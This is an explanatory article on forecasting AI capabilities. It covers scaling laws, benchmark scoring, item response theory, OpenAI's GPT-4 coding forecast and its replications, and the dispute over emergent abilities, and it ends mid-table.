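# Can competence on easy tasks forecast competence on hard tasks in AI?

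## What it means to forecast hard tasks from easy ones

Forecasting hard tasks from easy ones means predicting how an AI system will do on difficult or expensive work, using results from work that is cheap to test. Most such forecasts concern language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to predict how a text continues by training on large amounts of text. Developers want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. Governments and safety researchers want to know before anyone can use it to attack a computer network. Testing those abilities directly is expensive, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Forecasters therefore test smaller models, or use easier questions or shorter jobs, and extrapolate from the results.

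### Loss and scaling laws

Loss is the easiest property of a language model to measure. It is a number for how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Before each piece, the model assigns a probability to every piece that could follow. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that did follow, averaged over a long text. If the model gave the right piece a 10% chance, its loss on that piece is 2.30, while a 50% chance gives a loss of 0.69. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss.

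Loss falls in a regular way as models grow, and a formula for that fall is a scaling law. The most common form, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use as well, is

loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large both became. If the exponent a were 0.3, a model with ten times the parameters would have half the middle term. A forecaster trains several small models, finds the constants that fit their losses best, and then puts in the N and D of a large model.

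Even this well-behaved quantity must be forecast with care. Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than training data, but Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Developers who followed the earlier advice trained their models on too little text. Later work traced the disagreement to details of method that matter most in small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that training settings had the largest effect in their experiments. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they could not fit a usable scaling law. With 256 combinations, models of 4 to 34 million parameters gave an accurate forecast for one of 268 million.

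### Benchmarks and scoring rules

Low loss is of little use in itself, because people want to know whether the model can do a task. To find out, they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and the rule matters more than one might expect.

Exact match gives credit only when the whole answer is right, so a long multiplication with one wrong digit scores zero. Multiple-choice scoring measures how often the model picks the correct option from a list, and random guessing among four options scores 25% on average. The usual measure for programming tasks is the pass rate, the share of attempts in which the model's code passes a set of automatic tests.

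A finer measure is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. Suppose that probability rises from 5% to 30% while one wrong option stays at 60%. The model has improved, but its multiple-choice score on that question stays the same because it still picks the wrong option. Part of the dispute over emergent abilities, those absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, is about this difference between measures. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared measures across 30 benchmarks and found that replacing accuracy with a continuous measure such as perplexity generally made forecasts from small models more reliable.

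### Four inferences

The claim that competence on easy tasks forecasts competence on hard ones can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

One kind of forecast uses small models to predict how large ones will do on the same task. Forecasters often take two steps, first predicting loss from model size and data, then predicting the task score from loss. The second step is much less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell with scale, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. Results also depended on the experimental set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores improved steadily for one research group's models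 but rose and fell for another's. The 39% figure describes one collection of tasks and models, and there is no reason to expect the same share elsewhere. Still, a good scaling law for loss does not guarantee one for the task score.

A different inference predicts performance on harder items from performance on easier ones. The model can stay the same while the questions change. An optician makes this kind of inference when listening to a patient read the large letters on an eye chart and guessing how far down the chart the patient will get.

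The inference from training on easy problems to solving hard ones is about learning, as when a piano pupil practises only simple pieces and then attempts a sonata. Researchers call success at this easy-to-hard generalization, and results conflict. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefit of training on easy problems was limited and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. That finding doesn't bear on the eye-chart inference, because scores on simple pieces might predict very well which pianists can play the sonata even if practising simple pieces teaches nobody to play it.

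Finally, people infer from short, automatically graded tasks to long or loosely specified work. An employer does the same when hiring an office manager on the basis of a ten-minute typing test. The short test is a proxy task, an easier or cheaper stand-in for the one that matters. In *Research Update* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agents attempted 18 real programming tasks. They often wrote code that worked but couldn't easily be used as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. The gap between passing tests and producing usable work has since narrowed but not closed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on the regular work of their own research group, Epoch AI, and the best two met 65% of the standards that a human employee would have to meet. They add that the 65% may consist largely of the easier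 standards, so it too may be a poor guide to performance on the harder ones. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark results, reached the employee standard.

### Hard for whom?

"Hard" is ambiguous too, since a task can be hard for people, hard for models, or merely long. Each step in adding up a thousand receipts is easy, but one mistake makes the total wrong. METR orders tasks by length, measured by how long they take people. A model's time horizon is the human working time of tasks it is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%.

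Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty mostly correlate weakly, and sometimes negatively, with how hard questions are for models. They collected thousands of models' answers to the questions in six benchmarks, estimated each question's difficulty from which models failed it, and compared this order with human measures such as school grade, answer length and number of reasoning steps. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the best match was 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems. The number of reasoning steps scored 0.49 on primary-school word problems and −0.08 on the competition problems.

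These comparisons all stay within a single benchmark, where the questions may span only a few school grades. Such a narrow range tends to hide a relation between human difficulty and model difficulty that a wider range would reveal. Models do worse on research mathematics than on primary-school sums, for example. But within one test, a forecaster who expects models to master the questions in order of human difficulty will often be wrong.

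### The logistic curve

Educational testing has a standard way to put ability and difficulty on one scale, item response theory. Its simplest version is a single curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The probability P that a test-taker answers an item correctly is 50% when the test-taker's ability equals the item's difficulty. For example, an easy item could have difficulty −2 and a hard one +3, while a model's ability rises in equal steps of 3.

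| Ability | Easy item (−2) | Hard item (+3) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 88% | 5% |
| 3 | 99% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.97% | 95% |

As ability goes from 0 to 3, the easy item gains only 11 percentage points, from 88% to 99%, while the hard one goes from 5% to 50%. Someone who watched only the easy item would report slow progress while the hard one was becoming solvable. From −3 to 0, the easy item gains 61 points and the hard one fewer than 5. The slope of the curve at any point is P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%, so the same small gain in ability raises a score of 99% about 25 times less than a score of 50%. The flat part of the curve near full marks is the ceiling, and the flat part near zero (or near chance) is the floor.

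In principle, a model's performance on the easy item can still predict its performance on the hard one. The log-odds of a correct answer, the logarithm of P / (1 − P), equal ability minus difficulty, so a forecaster who knows both difficulties can subtract the difference, here 5, from the log-odds of the easy item to get those of the hard one. In practice, this forecast is unreliable when the model scores close to 100% on easy questions. If a model answers 198 out of 200 easy questions correctly, the formula predicts 40% on the hard item. With 199 correct, it predicts 57%. A single question, which might come down to luck or a misprint, changes the forecast by 17 percentage points.

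When a test is so hard that models score near zero, it barely distinguishes between them. On a test of 30 questions at difficulty +3, a model of ability −3 would get 0.07 right on average, so it would usually score zero, as would a much weaker model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's first two GPT models, which would both score 0% on a set of very hard mathematics problems although the second was far more capable. Guessing makes differences in ability even harder to detect. If the 30 questions had four options each, a rise in ability from −3 to 0 would lift the expected score from 25% to 29%, but luck alone typically shifts such a score by about 8 percentage points.

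Real benchmarks mix items of many difficulties, which helps, but often less than their size suggests. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu et al., 2026) estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 popular benchmarks and found that 8 had a gap with no items covering at least a tenth of their difficulty range. A model can improve within such a gap with almost no change in its score, and rerunning the test does not reveal the improvement. One of the 8 was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems on which leading models now score almost the same. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), which notes the similar scores on HumanEval, found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated.

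The curve assumes that one number describes a model's ability and one number describes an item's difficulty, whichever model attempts it. Ho and colleagues, who fitted a similar curve to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, acknowledge that this is false but use it because it is simple and fits fairly well. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a benchmark of software repairs, and several of them did worse than predicted on one that involves images. Some versions of the theory add a second number for each item, its discrimination, which sets how steeply success rises with ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses one of these versions for language models. The second number makes the curve more flexible, but each model's ability is still a single number.

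### What early warning requires

For a forecaster who wants warning of a dangerous or disruptive ability, an easy test has to meet three conditions.

Forecasting a hard ability requires a signal that rises above the floor before the ability arrives. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works best for tasks that AI systems already do at some minimal level, and poorly for tasks they cannot do at all. Erdil's example is a table of AI abilities from 2016 that includes neither programming nor mathematics, so nobody could have used it to extrapolate a trend for either. The signal must also exceed the noise. Heineman and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter model's score on one science benchmark varied over a range of 1.7 points near the end of a single training run. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio predicted well whether a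 ranking of small models would hold for larger ones.

The link between the easy task and the hard one must also be stable. In the example above, the hard item is always 5 units harder than the easy one. Suppose a developer trains a model on questions much like the easy item, making that item 2 units easier for the model but leaving the hard item unchanged. At ability 0, the model then scores 98% on the easy item. A forecaster who does not know about the training infers an ability of 2 and predicts a score of 27% on the hard item, but the true figure is 5%. Hong and colleagues compare such training to coaching a student for a college entrance exam. A forecast that is too high in this way causes a false alarm. If the training instead helps on the hard task and not the easy one, the forecast is too low and the alarm comes too late, which is worse.

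The last condition is enough lead time to act. A safety team might decide to raise the alarm when a model reaches 10% on the hard item. By the curve, ability must rise another 2.2 units before the model reaches 50%. If ability grows by one unit a year, the team has more than two years. If it grows by four units a year, the team has less than seven months. At that faster rate, a model tested only twice a year could go from just under 10% at one test to 45% at the next. The model would reach 10% on an easier proxy, of difficulty +1, two units of ability sooner. That would give the team another six months at the faster rate, provided the link between the proxy and the hard item holds.

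## OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) presented the results of GPT-4, then the company's most capable language model. Before the training run ended, OpenAI had predicted how well GPT-4 would do on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and the prediction turned out to be close. It was based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the total amount of calculation used in training. The report explains the method in about a page, and several research groups have since tried to find out how widely it applies.

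OpenAI also accurately predicted GPT-4's loss, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Researchers already knew that loss follows scaling laws. Task scores are much less regular, so the forecast of the coding score was more ambitious.

### Why OpenAI fitted the logarithm

OpenAI's formula is

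average of −log(pass rate) = α / C^k

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI took the negative logarithm of a model's pass rate on each problem and averaged the results. A pass rate of 1% gives 4.61, 10% gives 2.30 and 100% gives 0. According to the formula, the average shrinks by the same factor every time compute grows tenfold.

OpenAI did not publish its constants. The table below uses invented ones, α = 0.5 and k = 0.2, and treats all problems as equally hard.

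| Compute relative to GPT-4 | −log(pass rate) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 3.15 | 4.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.99 | 13.7% |
| 1/100 | 1.26 | 28.5% |
| 1/10 | 0.79 | 45.3% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 60.7% |

A forecaster who has trained only the two smallest models sees the middle column fall from 3.15 to 1.99, a factor of about 1.58. Dividing by 1.58 three more times gives 0.50, or a pass rate of 61%. Extending the pass rate itself would give a wrong prediction. Adding the same 9.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute would give 42%, and multiplying by the same factor each time would give about 450%.

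The logarithm works better because pass rates often follow an S-shaped curve, much like the logistic curve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that a power law for the score itself bends in only one direction. If the score's negative logarithm follows a power law instead, the score traces an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100%. Loss is also the negative logarithm of a probability, which may be why it follows a similar curve, though nothing guarantees that it will.

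The logarithm also shows progress at very low pass rates. A rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, though it would be hard to see on an ordinary graph of pass rates. But using the logarithm requires measuring these low rates. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, a test of 1,000 tries will record no success about 90% of the time, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore restricted the formula to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, given a large number of attempts.

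An average of logarithms differs from the benchmark score because it is far more sensitive to problems that a model almost never solves. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its score is 45.5%, but averaging the logarithms of the two rates and converting back gives 9.5%.

### Which problems counted

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. OpenAI's published graph covers only the third-easiest group, which contains 23 problems. OpenAI reported that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

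The forecast was least accurate on the easiest problems, which seems odd, and OpenAI does not explain why. One possible reason is that problems that happened to suit the smaller models would have been sorted into the easiest group, and a larger model might not share that advantage. Another is that the formula lets the failure rate shrink towards zero, but an ambiguous problem or a faulty test can cause a model of any size to fail. Even a few such failures look large on the logarithmic scale. A model that scores 96% where the forecast was 99% misses by only 3 percentage points, but its −log(pass rate) is about four times the predicted value. The shortfall may therefore have been small in practical terms.

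The 15 omitted problems are a more serious gap. OpenAI predicted a large model's performance from that of small models on the same problems, all of which the small models could already solve occasionally. It did not predict performance on hard problems from performance on easy ones, or publish a forecast for the full benchmark, on which GPT-4 scored 67.0% and its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 48.1%. The omitted problems matter most to anyone who wants warning of an ability that small models lack, but the method can't forecast performance on them because there is no pass rate to start from.

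Within those limits the result is good evidence. OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended, using only information from before training began, so it could not have adjusted the curve to fit the outcome. But it withheld GPT-4's size, compute and training data, so nobody outside OpenAI can redo the fit. HumanEval is also the only task for which it reported a forecast of GPT-4's score. OpenAI warned that some abilities remain hard to predict, and gave the example of hindsight neglect, a task on which earlier models had done worse as they got larger but GPT-4 did better.

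HumanEval has since become saturated. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), published 16 months after OpenAI's report, lists a score of 92.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Further tests of the forecasting method therefore need to use other tasks.

### Repeating the forecast with other models

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried nearly the same formula on Pythia, a public family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They gave the models many attempts at 128 primary-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Then they predicted the result of the model trained with the most compute from the results of models trained with less, gradually lowering the limit on how much compute those models could have used.

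On GSM8K, the forecasts were reliable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute, and even then the predicted −log(pass rate) was typically off by about 10%. Forecasts of the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts required models within a factor of about 30. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's score across a compute gap of at least 1,000 times. It had also devoted much of the GPT-4 project to training methods that behave predictably across model sizes, which may account for part of the difference.

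Schaeffer and colleagues added a constant to the formula to represent failures that remain no matter how much compute is used. With few attempts per problem, they estimated the constant at about 2, which would cap the pass rate at about 14% for a model of any size. Yet the largest Llama 3 model scored 96.8% on GSM8K in 2024. That model had different training data and further training after the stage the formula describes, so its score is not a direct test of the cap. But it does show that a curve that fits one family of models can be badly misleading if read as a limit on the technology.

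Krajewski and colleagues at Apple had more success predicting across a smaller increase in compute. They trained their own models, with up to 17 billion parameters, using the same recipe, and fitted the negative logarithm of accuracy on 12 benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests, they first corrected the scores for guessing. Their predictions for models with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit had an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The error was 1.7 points on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K, which had the largest error of the 12 benchmarks.

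These forecasts also needed small models that had some success. Krajewski and colleagues used only results at least 5 percentage points above chance, and they found that fits became brittle below a compute threshold that varied by task. Models they trained only on general web text did no better than chance on code and mathematics, so those tasks had no trend to fit.

### Predicting the likelihood of the answer, then the score

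Other forecasts take two steps, from compute to the probability of the right answer and from there to the score.

Meta forecast how its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, would score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from primary school. It trained small models using up to 10^22 arithmetic operations, while the large one needed 3.8 × 10^25, or 3,800 times as many. Meta fitted a straight line relating compute to the log-likelihood of the correct answer, and an S-shaped curve relating that likelihood to accuracy. It reports that the combined forecast only slightly underestimated the final result.

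This is impressive, but the test was easier than the factor of 3,800 suggests. Meta also used its older Llama 2 models to fit the S-shaped curve, and the largest of these had about a fiftieth of the new model's compute, so Meta had to extrapolate only the likelihood across the whole gap. The scores on ARC Challenge were also close to the maximum. The 405-billion-parameter model scored 96.9% after its full training, and a version with 70 billion parameters scored 94.8%. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, even a sizeable error in the likelihood barely changes the predicted score.

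*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more open test. It used a "ladder" of 16 small models to forecast the performance of two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The small models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each size was trained on four different amounts of text. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two larger models combined.

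For each benchmark, Bhagia and colleagues fitted the formula for ordinary loss to the loss on the correct answer. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 copies of the small models saved at different points in training. They counted a question as correct if the model assigned a higher probability to the text of the right answer than to the text of any other option. Models this small give no useful signal when they must instead name the letter of the right option.

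| Benchmark | Error for the 7-billion model (percentage points) | Error for the 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag (continuing everyday scenes) | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
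| ARC Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |

Four of the forecasts are good enough to guide decisions about training, and two are poor. The worst is for ARC Challenge, where the ladder predicted scores that were too low. Meta's forecast for the same benchmark was accurate, so one lab's success in forecasting a benchmark evidently doesn't guarantee another's.

It is also not obvious in advance which quantity to put between compute and score. When Bhagia and colleagues used loss on ordinary web text instead of loss on the correct answers, the errors on ARC Challenge fell to 0.9 and 2.5 points, but those on HellaSwag rose to 3.7 and 4.7. They knew which choice was better for each benchmark only because they had the large models' results. They suggest using the noise in a small model's results near the end of its training as an advance warning sign. Across ten benchmarks, noise in the loss correlated at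 0.82 with the error in converting loss to accuracy for the 7-billion model. But ARC Challenge, the worst forecast, was only the sixth noisiest of the ten, so this check would not have singled it out.

A small error in the first step can also become a large one in the second. In one variant, Bhagia and colleagues used a loss that takes the wrong options into account. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and a loss of 0.65 to 83% accuracy. A forecaster whose first step is off by 0.04 could therefore mistake a competent model for one that guesses.

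Krajewski and colleagues concluded that skipping the intermediate step is better. In their comparison, two-step methods missed by 4.4 to 4.7 percentage points on average, while their direct formula missed by 1.5. The two-step curves sometimes fitted the small models better but still gave worse predictions. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with average errors above 30 points when they predicted accuracy in one step. The findings are less contradictory than they look, because the studies used different formulas and predicted over different distances. Bhagia and colleagues fitted a one-step formula with seven adjustable constants to only 16 models, while Krajewski and colleagues' formula had two constants. Bhagia and colleagues also predicted the accuracy of models with about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest model in their ladder, compared with 6.7 times in Krajewski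 and colleagues' experiments at Apple. Nobody has yet compared the simple formula with the two-step method over a gap as large as OpenAI's or Meta's.

All of these groups chose benchmarks on which a forecast had some chance of working. Bhagia and colleagues left two noisy benchmarks out of their main results. The broader survey by Lourie and colleagues is a useful counterweight. Some later papers cite its figure of 39% (18 of 46 tasks) as the share of scaling laws that extrapolate reliably, but the survey sorted tasks by the shape of their trends. Lourie and colleagues did not fit curves to small models and then check the predictions for large ones.

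The distinction matters because their standard was a nearly straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Scores that stay flat and then climb fail that standard, although an S-shaped curve may fit them well once some of the small models' scores have begun to climb. The survey also has little bearing on programming, since none of the 46 tasks required the model to generate its own answer, as Schaeffer and colleagues note.

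Even so, the survey gives two reasons for caution besides the headline figure. First, the result can depend on which text is used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on a reading test at a given loss. RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on web text, and C4 looked better when it was measured on program code. Second, a task can seem to have no trend because the set of models is too narrow. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend, but another group's models, whose losses covered a wider range, did show one. A forecaster who has only a few similar small models may therefore be unable to tell whether a task is predictable.

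### Reading along expert solutions

None of these methods helps much with a problem that small models never solve. A newer approach is to measure how well a model predicts the text of a solution written by someone else. Similarly, a person who couldn't have found a proof may still be able to guess its next line while following it, and better guesses may mean that the person is closer to finding such proofs alone.

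Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) quantify this idea in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They feed a model a problem together with an expert solution. At each token (a word or piece of a word), they record the probability the model gives to every possible next token before it receives the expert's token. From these probabilities they compute ten measures, such as whether the expert's token was among the five most likely, how high it ranked, and how uncertain the model was. They average each measure over the last 1,000 tokens of the solution in eight different ways, some of which give more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is unsure. This gives 80 proxy metrics per model and task. The procedure takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write a solution.

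The "experts" in the main experiment were three strong AI models, whose solutions Patel and colleagues used without removing the incorrect ones. The task was to rank 18 candidate models, from six families and with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks of competition mathematics, competitive programming, science and professional knowledge. Patel and colleagues trained a simple ranking formula on four of the benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every possible split.

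They measured success by rank correlation, where 1 again means the same order. The formula reached 0.81 on average, while loss on general web text reached 0.36. Web text is a weak baseline because it has little to do with olympiad problems, but a version of loss computed on expert solutions did no better, at 0.33. The formula's advantage comes largely from combining measures, rather than from the choice of text alone, since the best single metric, chosen in the same way, reached 0.54.

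To test whether their proxy metrics could forecast accuracy as well as rank existing models, Patel and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through its training. They fitted curves relating accuracy to the proxy metrics, using results from up to 80,000 training steps, and checked them at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times the compute. Over ten benchmarks the average error was 2.4 percentage points, against 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. On five of the ten, loss or compute gave a more accurate forecast than the proxies. The proxies did better on average mainly because they avoided large errors. Their largest error was 6.9 points, while the other two methods were each off by about 13 points on one benchmark.

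Patel and colleagues found the correlation of 0.81 on hard benchmarks, without extrapolating. Their extrapolation over 18 times the compute was on easier multiple-choice tests, including ARC Easy and PIQA. It also followed a single model through training, whereas OpenAI and Meta predicted larger models from smaller ones. On the hard benchmarks, they showed that the proxies follow smooth curves, which they could extend to about four times the compute, but they did not predict accuracy that way. They also have not tried the method on tasks where a model must act over many steps. It is still an open question whether measurements of a model reading a solution can be used to predict when its successors will produce one.

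## Multi-digit arithmetic and the dispute over emergent abilities

Addition was an early example of a task that small language models almost never got right and a larger one usually did. OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, its 2020 model, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. To test their arithmetic, it showed each version a few solved sums and then asked for the answer to a new one. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) gives the scores for three-digit addition. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports a marked jump between the two largest versions across its ten arithmetic tasks.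 Anyone who had tested only the small versions would have seen scores near zero and no trend from which to forecast the jump.

### The case for emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called abilities like this "emergent" if they were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They concluded that nobody could predict these abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above that level.

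Much of their evidence came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from 450 researchers, introduced in *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022). One of its arithmetic tests combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's score on this test rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, and that of Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues found similar jumps in unscrambling words and in answering questions in Persian. They then sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand and listed 67 as emergent, including 42 that no model had managed before Google's PaLM. They acknowledged that the sorting was partly subjective. It also put arithmetic tests in different categories, with one called "simple arithmetic" among the tasks that improved smoothly.

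Flat scores misled experts too. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers thought the model's design might be to blame and proposed a different one, but PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance using the same basic design.

These jumps are compatible with a loss that falls smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season. The loss is an average over a large body of text, and any one task is a tiny part of that text. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. If the model's probability for the right digit rose from 10% to 90%, the loss on those tokens would fall from 2.3 to 0.1, but the overall loss would fall by only about 0.00002, which is too little to notice on a graph.

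### How exact match produces a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mainly from the way researchers scored the answers. (Schaeffer also led the later study of the Pythia models.) They started from the assumption that a model's loss on each token falls as a power law. If every digit is one token, the probability p of getting a digit right is

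p = exp(−(c / N)^a)

where N is the number of parameters and c and a are positive constants. This probability rises gradually towards 1 as the model grows. Exact match, however, requires all L digits of the answer to be right. If the digits are independent and equally hard,

exact match ≈ p^L

while the average number of wrong digits is L × (1 − p).

| p | Exact match, 5 digits | Exact match, 10 digits | Wrong digits out of 5 |
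|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 11% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 0.05 |

When per-digit accuracy p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model makes 1.5 fewer mistakes per five-digit answer, and its exact-match score goes from 3% to 33%. The earlier rise in p from 0.1, which is pure guessing, to 0.5 adds only 3 percentage points. The score rises later for longer answers. This fits the GPT-3 results reported by Wei and colleagues, in which the model could do three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters but four- and five-digit addition only at 175 billion.

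The formula also explains why OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score could work. −log(p^L) equals L times −log(p), and −log(p) is the loss on a single digit. So if the loss per digit follows a power law, −log(pass rate) follows one too, with the same exponent. The exact-match score is then predictable, even if its rise looks sudden on an ordinary graph.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four GPT-3 models that were open to outside users, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Under exact match, performance on longer answers showed the familiar jump with model size. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved gradually with size. Roughly as the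 formulas predict, exact match fell geometrically as answers got longer, while edit distance grew in proportion to length.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that some of the rescored curves are irregular. But four models are too few to establish how smooth a curve is. The largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, and these data can't show what happens between those two sizes.

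For models they could not query, Schaeffer and colleagues checked which metrics produced the reported jumps. They found possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, using a formula that compares a model family's total gain with its typical gain from one size to the next. Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities included only 4 metrics, and two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped on some tasks, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored those tasks with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer.

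The count is weaker evidence than it looks. If BIG-bench's contributors scored most of their tasks by exact match or multiple choice, most jumps would appear under those metrics whatever caused them. The count also depends on the threshold for calling a jump emergent. Berti and colleagues say that Schaeffer and colleagues required an emergence score above 100, and give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call that a jump, but its emergence score is only 8.5. Schaeffer and colleagues note, however, that a few of BIG-bench's tens of thousands of combinations of task, metric and model family would show a jump by chance.

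In their last test, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of photographs with an error below a fixed threshold, an ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect by giving credit only to networks that classified several handwritten characters in a row correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump without any sudden change in the model, but not that this happened in GPT-3.

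Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring rule as a cause of the jumps. They warned that exact match might hide gradual improvement, and on six BIG-bench tasks they found that LaMDA's loss on the right answers fell while its scores were still close to chance. But when they gave partial credit on three tasks, including the arithmetic test, the jumps remained. They concluded that exact match was at best an incomplete explanation.

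### Pass rates too small to see

Small models can also seem to lack an ability because the test has too few questions. A model with an accuracy of 0.4 per digit gets all five digits right about 1% of the time. On a test of 100 sums, it would average one success and have a 36% chance of scoring zero. At 0.2 per digit, it would succeed about once in 3,000 sums, so it would almost certainly score zero on the same test. A model could therefore double its accuracy per digit with hardly any visible effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models many more sums, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match.

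In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave models more attempts at each question instead of more questions. Their method, PassUntil, lets a model keep trying a question until it has passed a set number of times, often once or twice, or has made about 100,000 attempts. The estimated pass rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts, so a model that passes once, on attempt 40,000, gets an estimate of 0.0025%. Easy questions take few attempts, so most of the computing power goes to hard ones.

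The estimates are biased upward when sampling stops at the first pass, because lucky early passes raise the average. For a true pass rate of 1 in 10,000, they average about 9 in 10,000. Continuing until there are a few more passes would remove most of this bias but require more samples.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, on different mixtures of text and code. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the pass rates of the largest. Their best method fitted a separate curve to each question. When a small model had too few passes on a question, the method used the model's loss on the correct answer instead.

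| Task | Predicted pass rate | Actual pass rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
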